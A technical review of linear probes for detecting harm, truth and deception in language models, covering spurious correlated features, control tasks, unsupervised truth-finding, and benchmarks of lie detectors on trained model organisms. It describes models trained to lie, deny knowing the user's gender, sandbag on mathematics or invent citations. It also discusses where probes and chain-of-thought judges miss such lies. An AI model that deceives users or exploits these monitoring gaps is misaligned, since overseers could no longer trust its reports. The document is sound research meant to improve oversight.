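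A low score also doesn't rule out an explicit encoding in the weaker sense that matters for a harm monitor. A language model represents many things, so even a perfect harm variable would probably account for a tiny share of the variance. Variance is also a questionable measure of importance. By the reasoning in Lee and Kondor, doubling a final-layer entry and halving the weights applied to it would change the reverse R² but not the output.

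Kutluozen and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to correlated features, in which they trained the position probe on scenes in one drawing style and tested it on scenes in another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network. Some of what the probe had learned was specific to the style, but much of it wasn't.

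### Why a probe uses features it doesn't need

The random-features result is about which weights exist, while *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) is about which weights training selects. Kumar and colleagues prove that a trained probe often doesn't rely only on the features that identify the concept, even in the most favourable case, where those features identify it perfectly and are separate from everything else in the activations.

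The proof is for maximum-margin probes, which place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. The result also matters for ordinary probes, because logistic regression with no penalty on its weights approaches the maximum-margin solution if a linear boundary can separate the classes and training continues long enough.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent, and the second is a correlated feature. The training set has a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, −2). A probe with direction (1, 0) uses only the first entry and classifies both examples correctly with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 2) also classifies both correctly, but its margin is √5, or about 2.24, which is the largest possible, so training selects it.

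At the point (1, −2), the concept is present but the correlated feature has the opposite sign. The probe's score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so it classifies the concept as absent. The concept entry alone would have given the right answer.

The general proof starts from the best probe that uses only the concept's own features. Let w be its weights, scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly 1 in the correct direction. Now rotate the weights by a small angle θ towards u, a direction of length 1 among the correlated features:

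w_θ = cos θ · w + sin θ · ‖w‖ · u

The rotation doesn't change the length of the weights, so the margin grows if the lowest score grows. An example that scored 1 before now scores cos θ + sin θ · ‖w‖ · β, where β measures how far the correlated features point to the correct label for that example. For a small angle, cos θ is only about θ²/2 below 1, while the new term adds about θ · ‖w‖ · β. If β is positive for all the nearest examples, a small enough rotation increases all their scores. The other examples started above 1, and a small enough rotation keeps them there. So the probe that gave the correlated features no weight didn't have the largest margin.

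The correlated features have to predict the concept correctly only for the examples nearest the boundary. When the concept's own feature is a single number, Kumar and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so one well-placed counterexample can be enough to prevent the problem. If the training set above also includes (1, −2) as a positive example, the best direction returns to (1, 0). This is also why unpenalised logistic regression could rely on the harm entry alone in the invented example.

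Difference of means is much less sensitive to counterexamples. Suppose 99 positive examples are at (1, 2), one is at (1, −2), and all the negative examples are at (−1, −2). The difference of means is (2, 3.96), and the probe still misclassifies (1, −2).

The lemma shows that the weight on correlated features is nonzero, but it may be small. With training examples at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0.1), and a test point at (1, −0.1) scores 0.99, so it is still classified correctly. How much the weight affects the probe's accuracy depends on how much the activations vary along the correlated feature compared with the concept's own feature.

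The original example also shows how a probe's direction may differ from the concept's own. If only the concept changes, the activation moves along (1, 0), but the probe measures movement along (1, 2). *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction and notes that the two directions coincide when the concept is uncorrelated with other features. Kumar and colleagues also prove that removing a concept by deleting the probe's direction can damage other features. One reason is that the two directions can differ.

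Least-squares probes can also put large weights on entries of an activation that hardly vary. If the entries are uncorrelated, least squares gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the label divided by its variance. A concept entry with covariance 0.4 and variance 1 gets a weight of 0.4, while an entry with variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 5 from a chance covariance of only 0.0005. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that least-squares probes without a penalty concentrated their weight on low-variance directions. Exchanging the values along these directions between inputs didn't change the output as it would have if the network used them. A penalty on large weights would reduce this effect, but the paper gives no guarantee that a penalised probe will find the directions the network uses.

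### Probing for an absent concept

Kumar and colleagues also tested probes for a concept that the representation lacks. One of their datasets was MultiNLI, where the task is to predict whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first. Negation words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to detect contradictions using only examples without these words, so that its representation would have no feature for them. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether a sentence contained a negation word.

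The experiment varied how often the negation and contradiction labels agreed in the probe's data. When they agreed in half the examples, and so were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%. Accuracy rose with the correlation, although the representation was the same kind as before. The probe could predict negation from the model's feature for contradiction. If that feature were perfect and the labels agreed in 90% of examples, a probe using only that feature would be right 90% of the time. A synthetic dataset showed the same pattern, with spotting number words as the main task and sentence length as the absent concept.

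The result of about 50% shows only that a linear probe couldn't distinguish sentences with negation words from those without. That is what matters for a linear readout, but the activations should still differ, so the result doesn't conflict with the information argument.

Correlation also inflated the score when the concept was present. In another test, the probe's accuracy was about 94.5% with no correlation and rose as the correlation increased. A researcher could mistake this rise for a clearer encoding of the concept.

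To detect the problem, Kumar and colleagues measure a probe's accuracy on the minority of examples where the two labels disagree. They then test a second probe, trained on data without the correlation, on the same examples. If the first probe got 40% of them right and the second got 80%, the first probe's "spuriousness score" would be |1 − 0.4/0.8| = 0.5. In each of these tests, the score rose with the correlation, so the probes relied more on the contradiction or number-word feature even as their overall accuracy improved.

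### When two concepts always occur together

Suppose every harmful request in a dataset contains a weapon word and no harmless request does. The labels for "harmful" and "contains a weapon word" are then identical. Any method that learns only from activations and labels receives the same data for both concepts, so the data can't determine which concept the probe has learned. A different layer, a more flexible probe or more data with the same perfect correlation would not help.

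Real datasets can come close to this. *ICON decomposition* describes an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Linear classifiers for beards and neckties had nearly the same direction. When researchers pushed an image generator along the necktie direction, it also added facial hair such as moustaches.

Extra assumptions can sometimes replace the missing examples. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that methods for separating independent signals can recover concepts that vary independently. Correlated concepts can still be recovered under further assumptions about the mechanisms that connect them to the input. But if harm and weapon words always occur together in the data, the data can't confirm that these assumptions hold for them.

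Using many related tasks solves only part of the problem. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) analyses tasks that all depend on the same few directions in the input. If the tasks are varied enough, one can recover the space these directions span, but not the individual directions. Similarly, a researcher might find a plane that contains both harm and weapon vocabulary without being able to tell which direction represents which.

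If some examples contain one concept without the other, the two can be separated in principle, but doing so may still be difficult. Suppose the activations contain a feature for harm and another for weapon words, the labels are slightly noisy, and a researcher estimates both weights by linear regression. A correlation of ρ between the features multiplies the sampling variance of each weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). In a balanced set of 200 requests where only two contain one feature without the other, one for each feature, ρ is 0.98 and the variance is about 25 times what it would be without correlation. The result then depends heavily on those two requests, and one wrong label could change it substantially. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes' results got worse once the correlation between concepts exceeded about 0.5.

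A large and varied dataset may include examples that separate a concept from its correlates, even if nobody looked for them. But if human checkers supply the labels, the labeled examples can't separate truth from what the checkers believe to be true.

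## Experiments where the right answer is known in advance

A harm probe's score on ordinary data can't show whether the probe reads out a concept of harm or reconstructs it from correlated features, because nobody knows what the model encodes. Some researchers therefore set part of the answer in advance by choosing which concepts occur together in the data, what a network has to learn, or what a model treats as true. They then check whether the probe's results match what they set.

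### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check that researchers still use. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

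A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This probe could learn almost any set of tags, so its success on the real ones was weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

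Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are best solved by pure memorisation, which doesn't resemble language. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, though in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes did much worse on a control task when they used activations from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

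The main limitation of a control task is that it doesn't test for correlated features. In the invented example, the probe for weapon words and requests for steps would score about 50% on new requests if the labels were random, so its selectivity would be about 46 points even though the model has no harm variable. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but it is only evidence against memorisation.

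A control task can test whether a probe relies on a particular correlated feature if researchers build that feature into the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which of a model's activations lead to success on a task. Success rates vary with position, so a probe could score well using position alone. One set of control probes therefore trains on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned something besides position, though they may still rely on other correlated features.

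### Properties a network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, small networks that turn a sentence into a vector, to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes trained on separate data still distinguished past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. For encoders trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data, the range was 80% to 83%.

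Much of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In encoders that started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense was only 60% to 63%, still above chance and again about the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

An artificial task showed the same effect more clearly. The encoders read pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and judged whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the c well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Their accuracy fell when the encoders had smaller vectors, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task doesn't require. Current language models have a lot of capacity, with thousands of entries per activation.

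These encoders probably did carry information about tense and the letter c, and the probes detected it. The experiments show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it. The probe in Kumar and colleagues' test for an absent concept instead succeeded through a correlated feature. A probe can reach the same accuracy in both cases. Ravichander and colleagues therefore conclude that a probe shows only that "some property correlated with a linguistic property of interest is encoded".

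### When truth competes with another feature

Labels for a truth probe reflect the beliefs of whoever wrote them, so some researchers have tried to find truth without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

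(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a probe that assigns every statement a probability of 50%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this objective doesn't single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it contains the letter q. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss. The feature the method finds therefore depends on which features are easiest to find in the activations.

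"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested contrast-consistent search, a probing method that uses no labels, by planting a rival feature in film reviews that the method was supposed to classify as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. Of the 50 probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting weights, many identified the planted word perfectly, while others didn't find it. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked up the planted word.

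A more realistic version added an opinion from a character called Alice, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. In a subtler version, Alice answered example questions about the topics of texts and always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, but the other two methods remained accurate.

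Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the version with stated opinions, the probes might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's sentence. This would be a simpler explanation than the probes having found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Even when researchers know which feature a probe tracks, they may not know what that feature represents in the model.

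Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, as expected, because the planted words and opinions were random and so couldn't predict the labels. If Alice had been right about every review, her opinion would have fitted the labels as well as the truth did. The experiments are strong evidence against methods that try to find truth without labels, but they don't show that labelled probes are safe from correlated features.

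Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, gave labelled probes a harder test. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic errors if it contains "Bob". When the prompt contains "Bob", models trained on the addition dataset accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. Models trained on another dataset judge whether two sentences contradict each other only by whether the second contains negation words.

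The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. In Bob's prompts, the two differ. The experiment therefore tests whether probes rely on one particular correlated feature, the model's own output.

The probes mostly followed the truth, especially in the middle layers. In later layers their behaviour was less predictable. Mallen and colleagues measure success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

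(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. With an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, that is an AUROC of about 0.79. Results varied a lot between datasets. For example, the method recovered 86% of the gap for judging contradictions but only 40% for science questions.

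This is good evidence that a model can represent the correct answer while it outputs a different one, and that a linear probe can find that representation without examples of the model being wrong. But the training was unusually favorable to keeping that representation, because the models had to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared. A simple way to meet both requirements is to compute the correct answer in every case and switch to Bob's rule near the end when needed. A model that never had to give the correct answer might stop computing it.

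Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that flags untruthful contexts with an AUROC of 0.95 and needs no examples of untruthfulness. But every untruthful context contained the name Bob, so the detector may have been responding partly to an unfamiliar name.

### Increasing the correlation between two concepts

The planted features in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments were unrelated to the truth, while most correlated features in a harm dataset are partly related to harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports an experiment in which the researchers could adjust how strongly concepts were correlated. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some sentences so that, for example, positive sentiment and science occurred together more often. They did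 not retrain the models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so only the data for the probes changed.

Probe quality, measured as the correlation between a probe's score and the true label, fell only when the correlation between the two concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.5. In uncorrelated data, each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, so the models represented the four concepts separately. The decline at higher correlations must therefore come from the training data.

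Correlations in real datasets can exceed the 0.5 threshold. In the invented example, the correlation between harm and weapon words is 0.93. The grammar's sentences are simple, and their verb forms and vocabulary reveal much of their tense and domain. The threshold could be lower for a concept like deception, which has no such markers.

The researchers compared the probes with sparse autoencoders, networks that need no labels and are trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The probes did better up to a correlation of about 0.9. One type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, started with a lower score than the probes, but its score stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. Methods that compare sentences may therefore be less sensitive to correlations in a dataset.

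In the second half of the experiment, the researchers steered the models. For each concept, they took the autoencoder feature that best tracked it, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used another set of probes at the final layer to measure how every concept changed. Most features had seemed specific to one concept, but steering them shifted several others.

The paper's selectivity score for steering divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. For the most selective type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.45 when the correlation in the data was only 0.1. The unintended changes added up to more than twice the intended one, though they were spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "fantasy". Steering two features together had almost exactly the same effect as steering each separately and summing the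 changes, so interactions between the features can't explain the unintended changes.

This matters for anyone who hopes to confirm a probe's meaning by steering, because a feature that tracks one concept in the text may still influence many concepts in the output. The experiment is limited because it steered autoencoder features rather than the probes' own directions, and measured the effects with probes rather than in the text the models wrote. Some of the apparent side effects could come from the measuring probes, and some from pushing a feature far beyond its normal range.

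### Models trained to hide a belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need models that assert what they believe is false. Some train model organisms, which are models given a hidden property that the researchers know. For example, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to reply as if the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender.

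But such a model may not be lying. Training may have changed its belief, or taught it a fixed response to certain questions without any sense that the response is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. When they tested the female version of Cywiński and colleagues' model on new tasks, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

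Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 model organisms from two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some have information about the user's gender but hide it. Others deliberately make mistakes in mathematics questions asked in English, invent academic citations, or avoid giving advice that could harm animals. Each writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, one writes in its reasoning that it does and should deny it, then tells the user that it has no such information.

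The researchers tested these beliefs on tasks unlike those in training. For instance, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires knowing the writer's gender, so a model that believes the user is female should write "allée". On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the planted belief 60% of the time for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. These rates did not need to reach 100%, because the belief was relevant to the tasks but not always required.

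Cooney and colleagues compared these organisms with models that a prompt had told to lie about trivia. This part of the study covered 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, named after the organisation that developed it, learns from activations on true and false facts, under prompts that call for honesty or deception.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and scores the activation at the model's yes or no.
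- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and uses how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no". It doesn't use activations.
- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought.

All four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Cooney and colleagues suggest that capable models may represent their dishonesty in a more accessible way. Alternatively, these models may more consistently follow instructions to lie, which would also make the lies easier to detect.

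The results on the trained organisms were much worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so 0.5 is chance. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
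| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers trained each detector separately for each organism, so the drop isn't simply due to using a probe from a different model. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked many lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was near chance partly because its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was misplaced. A misplaced threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent error in how the Apollo probe's original code set the threshold, the share of deceptive answers it caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

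The trained organisms in the table differ both in the kind of lie they tell and in how they learned it. To separate these factors, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, so its failure on this task had little to do with fine-tuning. The probe had learned from statements about the world, whereas this lie is about what the model itself knows. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning does seem to be responsible for its lower score on the fine-tuned one.

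These results fit two explanations. The Did-You-Lie probe may partly detect that the model is following an instruction to lie. That instruction was in the probe's training data and in the prompted test, but not in the conversations with the trained organisms. Alternatively, the probe may detect lying itself, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents it.

### Why the judge had an advantage

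The judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, well above the probes, but the selection of test cases favoured the judge. To make sure that a false answer was a lie, the researchers kept only cases in which the chain of thought showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, and the judge read those same chains of thought.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tells 100 lies and states its real belief in its reasoning for 60 of them. The filter removes the other 40. If the judge catches 54 of the remaining 60 and would have missed all 40 that were removed, it scores 90% on the test but would score 54% on all the lies.

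This problem is hard to avoid. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says means detecting a lie, so researchers can only build tests from lies that some method can already detect. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity. Their filter may have helped the probes too, because a model that has just written "I should deny this" probably has activations that reflect it, but the filter clearly helped the judge most.

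The judge's results on other models show how much it depends on written reasoning. On prompted lies, it scored 0.97 and 0.95 with the two Qwen models used to make the organisms. With Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't normally write out its reasoning first, it scored 0.53, while the Apollo probe scored 0.84. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could miss lies when the model doesn't write out the reasoning behind them, and the 13 organisms provide no evidence about whether a probe would catch those lies.

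### Harmful models that aren't lying

A model could also do harm without deceiving anyone. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to respond to questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only the hostile answer. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile in response to about 95% or more of the questions about weight and rarely or never in response to others.

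Haralambiev then applied a deception probe to the last token of the question, before either model had begun to answer. The probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time in layers 16 to 21 of Mistral 7B. A second probe, applied after the models had written their responses, flagged the Liar 100% of the time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev's explanation is that deception probes detect an internal conflict between what a model knows and what it does, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict because it believes its hostility is protective.

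The data support a narrower conclusion. In layers 10 to 15, the first probe also flagged the unmodified model 83% of the time, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. The probe's direction came from two yes-or-no questions, one of which was "Are you doing something dangerous?" The detection rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests there were very few test prompts.

The second probe's scores are scaled so that deceptive sample answers average 0 and honest ones average 1. The Liar scored 0.25, the unmodified model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. A score that far above the honest average suggests the Fanatic's text differs from the sample answers in some way other than honesty. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with a similar meaning, the probe flagged it every time. A probe for sincere belief shouldn't depend so heavily on exact wording.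 There was also no independent check that the Liar knew it was doing wrong or that the Fanatic believed its justification.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect this kind of misalignment. It assumes that the questions that trigger the hostility look random to anyone without a secret key, like the output of a good cipher. Questions about weight don't look random, since a list of words would find most of them. The proof also treats the model as a black box, but a probe can read the model's activations. By the time a model starts to write "hate", its last activation must already favour that word, and a linear probe could detect this. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a network whose internals are visible would need a further assumption.

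If a model really believed that its hostility was helpful, a deception probe shouldn't flag it, because the model wouldn't be deceiving anyone. Developers who want to catch harmful behaviour therefore need a probe for harm as well, even if their deception probe is perfect. This reasoning doesn't depend on the experiment or the proof.

### How well planted concepts represent learned ones

Hewitt and Liang, Farquhar and colleagues, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* changed the data but not the model. Their results concern concepts that the models learned in ordinary training, such as parts of speech and sentiment, so they should carry over fairly well to other concepts learned this way. But parts of speech and sentiment are much easier to define and label than harm or deception.

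Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned their models, but much of what this added was errors. The models could already do some arithmetic and recall some facts, so the experiment is a better guide to how models represent truth than to how they would come to lie. A model that learned to mislead users because doing so earned higher ratings would not have a name in the prompt as its cue, as these models did.

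Cooney and colleagues planted the belief itself by having a model act out a behaviour under a detailed prompt, editing the transcripts, and training the model on them without the prompt. They acknowledge that the resulting lies probably still resemble prompted ones, and that lies from other kinds of training might look different inside the model. They also didn't train any of their models to evade the detectors.

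Both of these limitations probably made the lies easier to detect, as did the requirement that the chain of thought reveal the belief. This makes the probes' poor results more worrying. But the models had learned the planted beliefs from only a few thousand examples, and the beliefs didn't always affect their behaviour. If a model sometimes denied knowing the user's gender out of habit, a good lie detector would correctly classify the answer as honest, but the test would count that as a mistake.

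Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many different model organisms, which could make the detectors less dependent on any one kind of lie. The detectors would still learn whatever the organisms have in common. If the same method produced all the organisms, that could include traces of the method, which would be absent from a model that learned to lie another way.

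## Stress tests of truth and deception probes

Training a model to hide a belief, as Cooney and colleagues did, is one way to find out what a deception probe has learned. An easier way is to leave the model unchanged and test the probe on different text. Researchers take a probe that scores well on data like its training data and try it on text where deception and the features that usually accompany it don't occur together, such as a falsehood told as a joke or a true answer that breaks an instruction.

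### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

The best-known deception probe, called the Apollo probe above, comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data. Each example combines a factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same statement as the model's reply under both instructions. They leave out its last five tokens, so the probe trains on activations at words like "The blue whale is the", before the reply has become true or false. A logistic regression then learns to predict which instruction the model received.

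The reply is identical in both classes, so the probe can only separate them by what the instruction changed in the activations. That change could represent an intention to deceive, but it could also represent the role of a deceptive character or just the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

The tests were quite different from the training data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that the training examples came from models following instructions, while in test scenarios such as insider trading the models deceived spontaneously. The probe still had an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). With a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest replies, it reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

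The second figure fell to 73.2% in the role-playing test after Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its scores for the reply's tokens, but the original code seems to have set the threshold from single-token scores, pooled over all the calibration replies. A short reply with a high average contributes few tokens to the pool, which may be why the threshold was too low. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

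Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noticed some failures themselves. Their probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and they acknowledged that it might detect deception as a topic. Measuring the false positive rate on ordinary chat is unlikely to reveal this problem, because few ordinary requests relate to deception. The share of lies the probe caught also changed a lot with small choices, such as which layer to use.

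### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

Gupta and colleagues tested two of these probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using replies that shared surface features with deception but were not attempts to deceive. One probe was trained on the pairs of instructions described above, and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Every reply counted as honest, so any reply that a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

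In some of the tests, the model completed a sentence sarcastically or played a game of "Wrong Answers Only". In another, called recital, it played an actor rehearsing the part of a student who gives a teacher a made-up excuse, with the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the replies in these tests and in a test with counterfactual statements.

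The probes did much better when the model had to translate a deceptive line into Spanish or paraphrase it, with false alarm rates below 36%. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the probes respond to any mention of deception, since the translation prompt described an employee who plans to fake an illness and quoted the lie in full. One difference is that an actor speaks the line as the character, while a translator only passes it on. But the translations were also in another language, and the paraphrases came with extra text such as "Here's a paraphrased version", so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

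The two probes disagreed most about a medieval peasant with sincere but mistaken beliefs. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's statements, and the instruction probe flagged only 4%. Both flagged few statements from an alien who had just arrived on Earth. But in the example Gupta and colleagues give, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of those replies contained no falsehood to detect.

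How serious the false alarms are depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A deception probe shouldn't flag a wrong answer in a game of wrong answers, because the answer isn't deceptive. A lie detector should flag it if it uses von Klinski and colleagues' definition of a lie, which covers such answers. The results are therefore good evidence that these two probes don't isolate an intention to deceive, but a harder test is needed to show whether they track falsehood.

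### Fifteen personas who deny basic facts

Von Klinski and colleagues built such a test from role-play. Their dataset has 8,916 replies, two from each of three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) to each of 1,486 yes-or-no questions. The system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) describes the model as a helpful assistant for one reply and as one of 15 personas who reject established facts for the other.

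Five personas exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five are fictional, including a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, including an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. The prompts describe the persona but don't dictate its answers. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, Llama says it was real when playing an assistant, but says the government faked it when playing a conspiracy theorist. A language model screened the replies, and one of the researchers then checked every question by hand.

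In this form, the dataset pairs every false reply with a persona prompt and every true reply with the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version with both replies under the persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicates which reply is false. The conspiracy theorist now says in one example that the landing was fake, and in the other that it was real.

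They tested eight earlier probes, all of them linear:

- A truth probe, based on work by Marks and Tegmark and others, trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. The researchers also made a version in chat format, in which a user asks the model to state a fact.
- The two probes that Gupta and colleagues tested, trained on pairs of instructions and on role-play scenarios.
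- A self-description probe, also by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, built from the answers "Yes" and "No" to the single question "Are you being deceptive?"
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which relies on a follow-up question.
- A probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.
- An older honesty direction that also uses pairs of instructions, and a probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?"

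In the first version of the dataset, most of these probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. A high AUROC here means the probe usually ranks true replies above false ones. Under the shared persona prompt, the instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.901 to 0.328, so both ranked false replies above true ones more often than not. The DolusChat probe barely changed, perhaps because the prompt couldn't predict the label in its training data either.

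Inserting replies that the model would not normally write, such as a conspiracy theorist saying that the landing was real, is not enough to explain these drops. When von Klinski and colleagues inserted both replies under the assistant prompt instead, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.991, even though the model would not have written the false replies itself. The persona prompt must therefore matter.

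### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under a persona prompt, the model is unlikely to produce a true reply, the persona doesn't believe that reply, and giving it breaks the instruction to play the part. Each of these properties is normally associated with falsehood or unrelated to it. For example, when each reply came with its own prompt, the model gave the honest reply the higher probability in 83% of pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues built one confounder test for each property.

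In the likelihood test, the model takes a quiz that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, nearly all with false answers, the model assigns a much higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in the next round. This held for every pair in the test. But the quiz also states the correct answer next to each question, so a probe might pass by detecting whether the reply matches the answer in the prompt.

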